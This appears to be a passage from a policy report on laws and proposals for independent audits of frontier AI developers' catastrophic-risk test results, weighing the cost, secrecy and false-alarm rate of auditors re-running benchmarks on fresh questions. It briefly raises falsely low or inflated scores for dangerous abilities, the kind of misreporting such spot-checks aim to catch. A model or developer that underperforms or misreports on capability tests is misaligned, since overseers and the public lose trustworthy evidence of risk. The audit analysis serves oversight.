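California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and how much outside evaluators took part, according to DLA Piper (2025). These summaries could help auditors decide what to flag, but the requirement doesn't entitle anyone to repeat a test. The final law also doesn't require yearly outside audits. An earlier version included them, starting only in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

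New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026, but it doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Lawmakers removed the original bill's requirement for outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. An earlier text from the New York State Senate would also have made developers keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the procedure. A rule like that would be very useful for a spot-check because auditors could see exactly which settings to use.

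Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on its findings. But the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's safety requirements, not whether the developer's scores are right. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. That ban might cover a falsely low score for a dangerous ability.

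Independent audits could also become a national requirement. In July 2026, two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for these audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the bill.

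### Cost, secrecy and false alarms

The Illinois audit requirement "remains contentious among some industry groups", according to FMG Law's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. Developers could object to a spot-check over cost, secrecy and false alarms.

Most of the cost would probably come from writing fresh questions. Suppose the 20 results come from five benchmarks, and the auditors use 500 old and 500 fresh questions for each. Running every question four times would produce 80,000 answers, which would cost $40,000 at 50 cents each. Writing 2,500 fresh questions at $100 each would cost $250,000. These prices are invented, and very hard problems or long tasks could cost far more. But auditors can use the same fresh questions for every model on a benchmark, and they don't need to check every result.

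An auditor paid by the developer it audits has a reason to please that developer, even if the fee doesn't depend on the findings. Brundage and colleagues therefore call for urgent work on other ways to fund audits.

Secrecy is a stronger objection to examining logs than to repeating a test. Outsiders can repeat a test by running the model, without seeing its weights or training data. Investigating a large drop in score may require those details, which competitors would like to have. The Illinois law lets companies restrict auditors' note-taking and require them to read sensitive material on site. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. These arrangements protect the company but don't let the public check the auditor's conclusions, as METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic showed.

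False alarms are hard to avoid. If honest changes in the hypothetical audit averaged −3 points with a standard deviation of 6, an honest result would have about a 5 percent chance of crossing the 13-point bar, so an audit of 20 honest results would lead to about one needless inquiry. Raising the bar by 5 points would reduce this to about one needless inquiry in every eight audits, but it would also miss all six results that fell by 16 points. How many inquiries are justified also depends on the base rate of inflated scores, which nobody knows.

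A false alarm does less harm if the auditors keep it private until the developer has had a chance to explain. Michigan officials published their list of suspicious schools before the schools had that chance. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The European Commission gives a company facing a possible fine at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings in writing.
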